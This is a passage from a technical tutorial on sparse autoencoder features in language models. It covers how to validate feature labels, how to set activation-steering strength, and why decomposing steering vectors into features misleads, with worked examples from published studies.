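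How you shuffle has to match how you collected the data. Several answers to one prompt aren't independent, so they should move together. With only three prompts in each group, there are 20 ways to divide them, so the p-value can't go below 0.05. If each prompt has one steered and one unsteered answer, you can swap the labels within pairs, and ten pairs allow 1,024 arrangements.

Comparing against the maximum controls the chance of even one false positive. Someone who wants a longer list and can tolerate some mistakes could instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives in the list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that common ways of validating features, such as reading examples, scoring labels and correlating activations with a task, don't control this rate. It proposes knockoffs, a method that compares each variable with a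 synthetic decoy.

None of these methods shows why a feature differs. If most of the flattering answers begin with "What a wonderful poem!", a feature for exclamation marks will easily pass the permutation test, and it will pass again on held-out prompts if their answers begin the same way.

### How automatic labels are made and scored

Neuronpedia has labels for many features, and labelling a shortlist yourself is cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used a typical method, in which GPT-4.1 wrote an interpretation of each feature from the 40 examples that activated it most, with 32 tokens of context around each. Labelling 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for scoring the labels. At that price, labelling a full dictionary of 262k features would cost about $24,000.

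Three kinds of score are common, and in each a language model has to predict the feature's behaviour from its label:

- **Detection:** the model reads a text and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- **Fuzzing:** the model reads a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In the prompt from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), it judges five examples at a time and is told that all, some or none may be correct.
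- **Simulation:** the model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.

A high fuzzing score is weaker evidence for a label than it seems. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that the wrong examples in Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests usually have more marked tokens than the right ones, with averages of 19.9 and 9.2 on 27 stored runs for Gemma 2 2B. A rule that ignored the label and only counted marks was right 98% of the time, compared with 79% for the language models. However, the rule's advantage on Gemma was no longer clear when it wasn't given the number of marks in the wrong examples. Chen also found no sign that the language models were exploiting the count. The labels may well be accurate, but a score of 0.8 isn't enough to show this, because a rule that ignores them can score higher.

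A simple control is to give the scorer the wrong label, since any drop in its accuracy is evidence of how much the right label helps. When Chen used ordinary passages cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it saw the right labels and 0.01 when it saw shuffled ones.

The scores are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same features of two non-Gemma models while changing the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels or the labels' wording. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. Average scores hardly moved, but on most measures the ten best features from two random draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable score overall, while fuzzing changed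 even when a label was only paraphrased. It is therefore a bad idea to choose features to study because their labels score well on a single draw.

The texts with the highest activations can be unusual, so a label based only on them may not describe the feature at ordinary levels. The protocol in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the feature's non-zero activations. It then tests the label on random texts and on harder ones, where the feature is inactive but another with a similar decoder direction is active. If a feature responds only to praise of someone's writing, the label "praise" might pass the first test and fail the second.

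### What activates a feature and what it does

Even a perfect score would only show that the label predicts when the feature is active. The effect of steering with the feature also depends on how later layers respond, which the labelling model isn't shown. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore adds descriptions based on a feature's effect on the output, and reports that combining both kinds of description works best.

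*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) turns the distinction into two scores. Both start from the logit lens, which multiplies a vector, here the feature's decoder direction, by the model's output matrix. This gives a list of 20 tokens that the feature should promote.

To compute the input score, you take the token with the highest activation from each of 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. The score is the share of these tokens that are also on this list.

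The output score measures whether turning the feature up promotes the listed tokens. You give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature there. You then take the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

P = (1 − r / |V|) p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is close to 1 for any highly ranked token and the score is roughly the increase in probability.

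Arad and colleagues measured both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most features scored near zero on at least one. They found only "a few" features with high values on both and did not give a percentage. One feature at layer 8, which responds to the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength it produced fluent text about hair.

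Input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third, and both were low in between. If Gemma 3 is similar, the scores will be of little use at two of Gemma Scope 2's four main depths, 50% and 65%. A feature that scores low on both may still be useful, since the scores are based only on individual tokens. A flattery feature might change the tone of a whole paragraph without making any particular word much more likely to come next.

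Removing features with low output scores improved steering. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the number of listed tokens in a 20-token continuation by about 0.4, from a baseline between 0.5 and 0.6. Removing the same number of features at random had no significant effect. The test is partly circular because the filter and the measure of success both count tokens from the same list.

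The results on AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, are better evidence because a language model rates whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. Wu and colleagues reported 0.19 and 0.14 for SAE steering at layers 20 and 31 of the 9B chat model. Arad and colleagues reached 0.55 and 0.47 by keeping only features that passed a threshold of 0.1, which they describe as a two- to threefold gain. But their unfiltered runs scored 0.29 and 0.39, so the filter raised the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Part of this gain comes from leaving out concepts that the SAE steers badly, because the filtered averages cover only the concepts whose features passed.

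Computing the output score takes about six seconds per feature on one A40 GPU, so a shortlist of 100 features takes ten minutes and a 262k-feature dictionary takes about 18 days.

Ranking features by activation can mislead about their effects, even when the behaviour is a single word. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) looked for features behind Gemma 2 9B's completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, a linear probe on the activations predicted the direction of a feature's effect in only 17–35% of cases where removing the feature had an effect. A prediction from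 the model's gradient was right in 91–97%. The gradient takes only one backward pass per prompt, so it is a practical way to choose which features to test with full ablation.

### The search for reasoning features

The January 2026 study by Ma and colleagues is the most thorough test of contrastive search on Gemma 3. Several earlier papers compared text containing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text and called the features that differed most between the two "reasoning features". Ma and colleagues tested whether these features respond to reasoning or only to the words that often accompany it.

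The paper gives a reason to expect the second. Suppose every reasoning text contains "wait", which adds a component of size 1 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning also has a total size of about 1, but it is spread over 100 directions and varies from text to text, so each direction gets only about 0.1. An SAE that sets anything below 0.2 to zero will keep "wait" and lose most of the rest. The paper's proofs cover SAEs with an L1 penalty or a TopK rule, but JumpReLU's thresholds would have the same effect in this example.

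The main experiments used the 4B and 12B chat versions of Gemma 3 and a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. For Gemma, they used 16k Gemma Scope 2 SAEs at layers 17, 22 and 27. The reasoning texts came from a dataset of hard mathematics problems (s1K) and a dataset of general questions, and the comparison texts were mostly web pages. Each group had 1,000 texts, cut to 64 tokens. The researchers ranked features by Cohen's d and kept the top 100 that also passed a Bonferroni-corrected significance test. The average d of these 100 was between 0.68 and 1.04, far higher than chance would produce with samples of this size.

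The lists depended heavily on the dataset. For the same Gemma model and layer, the top 100 features from mathematics and the top 100 from general questions shared only 11 to 32.

To test whether features responded to surface words, the researchers found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted them into the ordinary texts. Most methods added three tokens, under 5% of the text, while others added short phrases. The researchers classified each feature by its largest effect size (d), as token-driven at 0.8 or more, partially token-driven from 0.5 and weakly token-driven from 0.2. In the main experiments, 45% to 90% of the features fell into one of these groups, and 23% to 66% were in the token-driven group. At layer 22 with the mathematics data, 90% of the 4B model's features responded to the inserted words, compared with 45% of the 12B model's.

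Inserted words can raise a feature's activation without accounting for all of its activity. For the 12B model at layer 22, inserting the words raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on real reasoning.

For up to 20 of the remaining features in each setup, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detects, then looked for counterexamples to its link with reasoning. It wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. It found counterexamples for all 248 features, and none met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. One feature in the 4B model responded to sentences of the form "To do this, I first need to …", including in directions to a ruined temple for tourists.

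The study ends with a small steering experiment on Gemma 3 12B. It added the direction of each of the top three features at layer 22, scaled to twice the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text. The model then answered problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and hard multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond.

| Accuracy on | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
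|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

Two of the three features lowered accuracy on AIME and all three lowered it on GPQA. The abstract describes the changes as "minimal", which seems inconsistent with a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drops there were two and five problems. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the steered model probably failed to give usable answers to many of them. The experiment used only one steering strength and did not compare the features with a random direction of the same size. Any vector that large might have done similar damage, so the results are very weak evidence about whether these features have a role in reasoning.

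The word tests are much stronger evidence, but they could miss a real reasoning feature. The search compared reasoning with web text, so a feature for drawing a conclusion, for example, might be active in both and never reach the top 100. The 64-token limit excludes anything that takes longer to develop, such as returning to an earlier step after finding a mistake. The model was also reading someone else's reasoning, and features that matter when it solves a problem itself may behave differently. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could respond to both a phrase and the reasoning around it.

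The counterexamples are open to question too. Inserting "First, I need to" may lead the model to predict that reasoning will follow, and a feature that represents this prediction should then be active. Some of the paraphrases read more like summaries than reasoning. In one, the sticker problem "requires basic arithmetic", and a description of the subtraction follows. A useful check would be to run the same procedure on a feature whose meaning is not seriously in doubt, such as one for French text. If Gemini could "falsify" that as well, the procedure would be too strict.

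Still, the study makes it very hard to justify calling something a reasoning feature just because it is at the top of a contrastive ranking. The same goes for flattery, refusal and deception features, since each of these behaviors also has its own stock phrases.

### Checks for a label

Before a label carries weight in an argument about a steered model, it should pass these checks:

1. **New prompts.** The feature should still separate the groups on prompts with different topics and wording. Because you chose the feature beforehand, this test needs no correction for the size of the dictionary.
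2. **Wrong labels.** A language model should predict the feature's activations better from its own label than from another feature's, on texts that include near misses.
3. **The right range.** If the feature's activation is around 40 in your steered runs and the label comes from texts where it was 400, read some ordinary texts where it is around 40.
4. **Words without the behaviour, and the reverse.** Insert the feature's top words into unrelated text, and rewrite examples of the behaviour without them. If the words alone activate the feature, the label should name the words.
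5. **Effect, if you claim one.** Measure what the feature does to the output at the strength you use, because a label can fit at one strength and fail at another.

A feature that passes the first four checks supports a claim such as "the feature for effusive praise became more active". To claim that this feature made the model flatter the user, you also need the fifth check and an ablation test.

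## Applying the steering and setting its strength

Once you have a direction, you have to choose how to write it into the residual stream, at which tokens, and how strongly. If you steer too hard, the model's text breaks down, and the SAE's features reflect the breakdown instead of the behaviour you wanted to study.

### Adding, clamping and reconstructing

The simplest intervention uses feature i's unit decoder direction, w_i, as the steering direction:

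h′ = h + c w_i

Every steered token gets the same push, even if the feature was already active there. The obvious way to clamp the feature at a value v instead is to encode h, change one activation and decode the result. But the decoder returns only the reconstruction ĥ, so the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ would disappear from the stream. Adding it back gives

h′ = ĥ + (v − f_i) w_i + e = h + (v − f_i) w_i

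where f_i is the feature's activation before the edit. Clamping that preserves the error is therefore the same as adding the decoder direction with a strength that varies from token to token. Where the feature is inactive, clamping at 5 and adding 5 do exactly the same thing.

A third intervention replaces h with ĥ, with or without edits to the features. The table shows each intervention applied to the toy SAE from the first section, using feature 1, which has an activation of 3.

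| Intervention on (3, 2, 0.4) | Result |
|---|---|
| Add feature 1 with a strength of 5 | (8, 2, 0.4) |
| Clamp feature 1 at 5 and keep the error | (5, 2, 0.4) |
| Clamp feature 1 at 5 and drop the error | (5, 2, 0) |
| Replace with the reconstruction, no edit | (3, 2, 0) |

In the last row, the vector changes even though no feature was edited. This change can be large in a real SAE. If the SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, the error is typically √0.2 ≈ 0.45 times as long as the activation's deviation from its average, which is comparable to the length of a strong steering vector. If you steer on reconstructions, the right baseline is the model running on unedited reconstructions, because a comparison with the untouched model would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of losing the error.

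Clamping sets the value you write for a feature, which may differ from the value the encoder returns afterward. In the toy example, clamping feature 3 at 3 gives (3, 2, 3.4), because the preserved error already contained 0.4 in that direction. The encoder then returns 3.4 for feature 3.

Clamping a feature at zero removes its contribution where it is active and changes nothing elsewhere, whereas adding a negative multiple of its direction pushes every token. You can also clamp below zero, although the encoder never produces negative activations. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for code errors to −5 times its highest activation in the training data, and Claude 3 Sonnet then predicted what a faulty program would have printed without its bug. When they clamped an addition feature to 5 times its maximum, the model treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as one that adds them, and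 answered 3.

### Which tokens to steer

A vector added to the prompt changes how the model processes the question, and it keeps affecting the answer because attention lets later tokens draw on earlier positions. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested features in Claude 3 Sonnet by steering both the user's question and the answer. They later suggested that steering only the answer might give cleaner results.

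When you steer only the answer, you usually want to start at the last prompt token. The activations there determine the answer's first word, so if you start at the first generated token, that word is always unsteered.

You could also steer only the last prompt token. This changes the first word of the answer directly and the rest indirectly, through attention and the words already chosen. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used this position but added a vector at every layer, and the text stayed coherent only for coefficients between −0.4 and 0.4. Vectors added at successive layers accumulate in the residual stream, so a small coefficient can produce a large total change.

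Some code steers whichever position is last at each step of generation, as in *They Infer What You Meant* (2026). Most programs store the results for earlier tokens and reuse them, so each position stays steered. If a program instead recomputes the whole text at every step, earlier positions lose their steering once they are no longer last. Two runs with the same stated settings could therefore give different answers if only one of them reuses stored results.

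Clamping is less reliable at chat-format markers and the start-of-text token. SAE training often excludes these tokens, so f_i may be less accurate there, and any error in f_i carries over to the steering adjustment v − f_i. It is safer to leave these tokens unsteered and to report that they were left unsteered.

### Strength relative to the residual stream

Since the effect of a given strength depends on the length of h, it helps to work with the relative strength, r = c/‖h‖. If ρ is the cosine similarity between h and the steering direction, then

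‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + 2rρ + r²)

cos(h′, h) = (1 + rρ) / √(1 + 2rρ + r²)

The first quantity, the norm ratio, measures how much longer the vector becomes. The second measures how far it turns. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with h, so ρ is close to zero. At layer 20 of the chat version, where Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average length of about 772, the formulas give:

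| Strength | Share of 772 | Norm ratio | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 26% | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 400 | 52% | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| 800 | 104% | 1.44 | 0.69 |

Gemma's layers rescale the stream to a standard length before processing it, so the cosine gives the size of the original content at the next layer relative to its usual size. At a strength of 400, this is 89%. As the strength grows, the stream comes to point in nearly the same direction at every token, whatever the text.

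If a feature's direction is not orthogonal to h, positive and negative strengths of the same size change the norm by different amounts. With ρ = 0.2, a strength of +400 gives a norm ratio of 1.21, while −400 gives 1.03. Adding several features also makes the steering vector longer. For example, three orthogonal directions with a strength of 200 each give a length of 346.

Measured changes can be much larger than the formula predicts. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added random directions with a strength of 345, the average norm ratio was 1.244 and the average cosine was 0.810. Adding an orthogonal vector of length 345 to one of length 772 would give a norm ratio of about 1.10 and a cosine of about 0.91.

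The gap arises because the length of h varies between positions. Suppose nine positions have a length of 450 and one, perhaps the start-of-text token, has a length of 3,670, so the average is 772. A strength of 345 gives a norm ratio of 1.26 at the short positions and 1.00 at the long one, for an average of 1.23. The average cosine is 0.81. These lengths are invented, but for orthogonal vectors the average ratio is never lower than the ratio at the average length, and the average cosine is never higher than the cosine at the average length.

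Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute a similar gap in their Qwen model to shorter vectors in the generated text. But they averaged the ratios over prompt positions, so uneven lengths within the prompt seem a more likely cause.

This affects what "half the norm" means. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a study that tried to recreate Golden Gate Claude with another landmark, found that vector lengths in Llama 3.1 8B roughly equal the layer number. That would make the length about 19 at layer 19, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report an average of 35 there. Their average includes chat-format tokens, which may explain much of the difference. I would report strength relative to the median length over ordinary tokens, along with the measured norm ratio and cosine.

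Multiples of a feature's maximum activation are not a reliable way to set steering strength. In Llama, the Eiffel Tower feature had a maximum activation of 4.77 at layer 15. The multiples of five to ten used for Claude would give strengths of about 24 to 48, or roughly 1.6 to 3.2 times the activation vector's length, but Llama almost always produced gibberish above 20.

### Why stronger steering eventually fails

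Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which the output matrix acts directly on the steered vector. They also assumed that the model had learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. If the steering vector is a raw mean difference, these assumptions imply that steering changes the probability of the next token z to

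p_c(z) ∝ p(z) exp(c M(z))

Here M(z) is the token's average log probability in contexts that show the concept, minus its average in contexts that don't. A token becomes more likely only while its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions. Stronger steering raises that average, so most tokens eventually start to lose probability.

For example, suppose the next word is "Eiffel" with probability 5%, "Paris" with 15%, and something unrelated with 80%, and their M values are 3, 2 and 0. At c = 1, the probabilities are 34%, 38% and 27%. At c = 2, they are 69%, 28% and 3%, and at c = 3, "Eiffel" has 87%. "Paris" is related to the concept, but its probability rises and then falls because "Eiffel" has a higher M. With enough steering, the model can only repeat the word with the highest M.

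The useful range of strengths lies between these extremes, where words related to the concept are likely but the model still has several to choose from. The range depends on the starting probabilities, which differ between prompts, so no single strength is best for all of them.

The simplified model assigns each token and each context to exactly one concept, although in real language either can involve several. It also leaves out everything between a middle layer and the output. However, Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked its predictions on eleven language models and found the same broad pattern.

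### Finding a usable strength

Calibration usually starts with a sweep. You might steer with relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, in both directions, and score the answers for the behaviour and for fluency. The lower limit is where the behaviour changes more than with a random direction of the same length. The upper limit is where fluency or accuracy falls below a level you chose in advance. Both limits can differ between features, so each feature needs its own sweep. You then test the chosen strength on prompts left out of the sweep, because the best of twenty settings will look good partly by luck.

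Some directions can be applied at high strength before the text breaks down. *They Infer What You Meant* steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model towards acknowledging what a user had shared without offering feedback, and defined strength as a multiple of the layer's average vector length. The model did this on 65% of 60 suitable prompts without steering, 82% at a strength of 0.5 and 98% at 1.0. At 1.5 the text was no longer coherent.

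The range was much narrower in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which steered the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with one feature at layer 15. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower, whether it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The first sweep used 50 prompts. At low strengths the answers were almost unchanged, and at high strengths the model produced strings such as "E E E E". The best results came at about half the typical vector length, close to the point where fluency dropped abruptly.

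The right strength also depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model answered well as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 but produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it clearly mentioned the tower at 11, but a strength of 8 had no obvious effect. There may be no strength that works for both prompts.

On 400 further prompts at the chosen strength, the average grades were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these averages is about 1.0, but the study reports 0.44. The study presumably calculated a harmonic mean for each answer, which is zero if any of the three grades is zero, and then averaged the results. If so, many answers must have scored zero on at least one measure, which the three averages don't show.

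A sweep this small is also noisy. With 50 answers at each strength, two settings have to differ by about 0.4 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. With 400, about 0.14 is enough. Comparing answers to the same prompt in pairs should reduce the noise.

Clamping the feature made the model mention the tower more, without reducing fluency or instruction following. Adding worked better in an earlier benchmark on Gemma, so this result may depend on the model or the concept. The study suggests that clamping might prevent excessive activations or counteract other features that suppress the tower. The algebra above supports the first explanation, if the clamping preserved the error. Since f_i is never negative, clamping at v can't push harder than adding v, and it pushes less when the text is already about the tower, which could help prevent loops.

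Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 and penalising repeated words also improved fluency. Both changes are useful if you want a pleasant chatbot, but in an interpretability experiment the penalty can hide repetition caused by steering, so it is better to calibrate the steering strength without it. Using up to eight Eiffel Tower features across several layers helped only marginally.

### Steering that fades

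Another way to avoid loops is to steer strongly at the start and then let the vector fade. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, did this with the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The strength at generation step t, counting from zero, was

c_t = c_0 / (1 + ωt)^k

With c_0 = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first step, about 119 at the second, 50 at the third and 3 at the ninth. After each addition, Xie rescaled the vector to its original length. This brings the norm ratio back to 1 but leaves the cosine unchanged, so the steering still turns the vector by the same angle.

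A constant strength of 600 made the 2B model write "Since Since Since…". With fading, a feature labelled as mathematical expressions raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 5.8% to 18.9%. On the 9B model, another feature raised accuracy from 22.4% to 52.2%. The scoring was generous, since an answer counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in the output.

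In the most informative comparison, Xie added the word "Since" to the 2B model's prompt instead of steering and got 18.4%, only about six fewer correct answers out of 1,319 than with steering. For the 9B model, adding "to" gave 51.6%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the first word, after which the model continues as it would without steering. Features read at the fiftieth token of such an answer mostly reflect the preceding text. Experiments with fading steering need an unsteered control that starts with the same word.

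Xie's results also show why held-out prompts matter. On the 9B model, k = 3 worked best on GSM8K and k = 4 on another dataset, and the main results use the best value for each. The gains are far too large to come from this choice alone, but it might explain the small advantage over adding a word.

### Anthropic's test of side effects

In October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic published a more systematic test of feature steering. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, using steering factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed relatively little between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the same range worked for all 29 features.

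We can't transfer this range to Gemma because we don't know what fraction of Gemma's vector length a steering factor of 5 represents. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be too short to show repetition that appears after a few hundred words.

Many features had the expected effects within the range. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views made the model choose anti-abortion answers more often. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points as its steering strength rose from −5 to 5, compared with 3.9 points for a feature about immigration. A feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature don't reliably predict what steering with it will do.

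The post doesn't compare these changes with the effect of a random direction, so some of them may be general disruption rather than a link in the model between, say, abortion and immigration. With 29 features and many bias scores, a few large unexpected changes are also likely by chance. But a later paper, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, also reports side effects. Steering against stereotypes suppressed the intended outputs in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones, so it makes sense to check for side effects in the chat version of Gemma even if steering the base version caused few.

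### What to record for every run

Each steered run needs a record of the model, layer, direction, steered tokens and sampling settings, along with the strength, norm ratio and cosine. It also needs several comparisons, all on the same prompts:

- An unsteered baseline, run through the steering code with the strength set to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a zero-strength run to detect differences between its copy of the model and the software that produced the original answers. It also always picks the most likely next token, so random sampling can't cause differences between runs.
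- Several random directions of the same length, added at the same tokens. If they change the behaviour as much as your feature does, the size of the push is a sufficient explanation.
- An unrelated feature at the same strength. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, clamped a refusal feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, and its scores for factual recall and reasoning fell. The model hadn't refused any of the benchmark questions, and steering an unrelated feature caused similar losses. A random direction might have missed this, since Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that feature directions can do more damage than random ones of equal length.
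- Fluency, including the length of the answers. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, the share of repeated three-word sequences had a correlation of −0.9 with the fluency grade, so it is a cheap first check. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), strong steering towards compassion increased answers from about 360 to 1,000 tokens. A longer answer gives every feature more chances to activate, which can distort a comparison of maximum activations.
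- Capability on tasks that have nothing to do with the behaviour, including some that need long answers.

The capability tests should also cover behaviour close to the target. Goyal and Daumé distinguish between preserving general abilities, preserving related behaviour, and preserving that behaviour when the inputs change. If you steer Gemma to refuse fewer harmless requests, for example, you should check that it still answers mathematics questions, still refuses harmful requests, and still refuses them when they are worded unusually.

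## Decomposing a steering vector into features

A steering vector made from contrasting prompts may contain more than the behaviour it was meant to capture. A vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, might also push the model toward talk about software, because all the prompts used to make it are questions to an AI about changes to its own behaviour. Listing the vector's features could reveal this and let you remove the unwanted part. The vector can be passed straight through the encoder because it has the same number of coordinates as an activation, but the resulting list of features gives almost no information about the vector.

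Mayne and colleagues studied why this happens in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using 340 pairs of multiple-choice prompts about corrigibility. One prompt tells the model that it will be less helpful to free users and asks whether it consents. They made the steering vector from 290 pairs and tested it on the other 50. Steering had the strongest effect at layer 14, measured by how steeply the model's preference between the two answer letters changed with steering strength. They decomposed the vector with a Gemma Scope SAE that has 16,384 features and an L0 of 173.

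### The zero-vector test

The encoder computes W_enc v + b_enc and applies the thresholds. If v is a vector of zeros, only the bias b_enc is left. A vector of zeros contains nothing, so a correct decomposition would have no active features. These are the five highest activations that Mayne and colleagues found for each vector:

| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
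| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 15471 | not in the top five | 11.84 |

The steering vector is far shorter than the activations at layer 14, so W_enc v is small and the bias largely determines the result. The same happened with vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Features 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second for all seven vectors.

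This test takes a few seconds on any SAE. If a feature activates about as strongly on a vector of zeros as on the steering vector, it is on the list because of the encoder's bias.

### Why a longer vector doesn't help

Scaling the vector up to the length of a normal activation is not enough to fix the decomposition, because the vector also differs from an activation in its content. Activations contain components that are present whatever the text, which Mayne and colleagues call default components. In the direction of feature 4888, ordinary activations have a large negative component. The SAE learned a positive bias of about 86 to offset it, so the feature's score is usually near zero. The activations for both prompts in a contrasting pair contain this default component, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves nothing to offset the bias.

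In the table, the steering vector raises feature 4888's score from 89.06 to 95.04, an increase of 5.98. A vector ten times as long would raise it by 59.8, to an activation of about 149, so scaling makes this feature look even more important.

Leaving out the bias works better. Subtracting the scores for one prompt in a pair from the scores for the other cancels the bias, so W_enc v is exactly the average change in each feature's score between the negative and positive prompts. But nearly all 16,384 features will have a nonzero change, including many that were inactive on both prompts.

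### Features that the vector suppresses

An SAE rebuilds an activation by adding up feature directions with positive coefficients. The difference between two activations should therefore have a negative coefficient for any feature that was more active on the negative prompt. The encoder can't return negative coefficients because JumpReLU sets every negative score to zero.

A list with only positive coefficients leaves out about half of the features that distinguish the prompts. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt were more active on the negative prompts. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features with the largest average differences were also more active on the negative prompts.

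When a steering vector points away from one feature, the encoder can also activate an unrelated one. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the steering vector points away from it. The encoder gave feature 14004 an activation of zero and instead activated feature 3517, which points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.82) and was rarely active on either kind of prompt. Someone reading the list of active features would conclude that the vector adds whatever feature 3517 represents, when the more natural interpretation is that it removes feature 14004.

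The toy SAE from the first section has the same problem, because feature 4 points partly against feature 1. Suppose the negative prompt activates feature 1 and the positive prompt doesn't:

| Calculation | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the positive prompt's activation (0, 2, 0.4) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Encode the negative prompt's activation (3, 2, 0.4) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
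| Subtract the second readout from the first | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encode the steering vector (−3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

Feature 4's score is −1.48 on the negative prompt and 0.32 on the positive one. Both are below the threshold of 0.5, so the feature is inactive on both prompts. But when the steering vector is encoded, the feature's score is the difference between the two, 1.8, which is above the threshold, so the feature activates. Leaving out the bias wouldn't help here, since the toy has none.

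### Fitting the decoder directions

One remedy is to discard the encoder and look for a few decoder directions that add up to the steering vector. Lewis Smith described an algorithm for this, gradient pursuit, in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), a set of short reports from Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers. Each step has three parts:

1. Find the decoder direction with the largest inner product with the part of the vector that is still unexplained, and add it to the chosen set.
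2. Adjust the coefficients of all the chosen features together to reduce the squared error.
3. Set any negative coefficient to zero.

The algorithm repeats this for a fixed number of steps, which limits the number of features. It doesn't use the encoder's bias, so a vector of zeros gives no features.

However, the problem with negative coefficients remains because of the third part. For the toy vector (−3, 0, 0), feature 4 is the only direction with a positive inner product, so the algorithm chooses it with a coefficient of 1.8 and can't improve the fit any further. This is the same wrong answer the encoder gave, and it leaves 64% of the vector's squared length unexplained. If you allow negative coefficients and choose the largest inner product regardless of sign, the algorithm finds −3 times feature 1, which matches the vector exactly. Smith included the restriction because SAE coefficients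 are normally positive, which makes sense for activations but not for differences between them.

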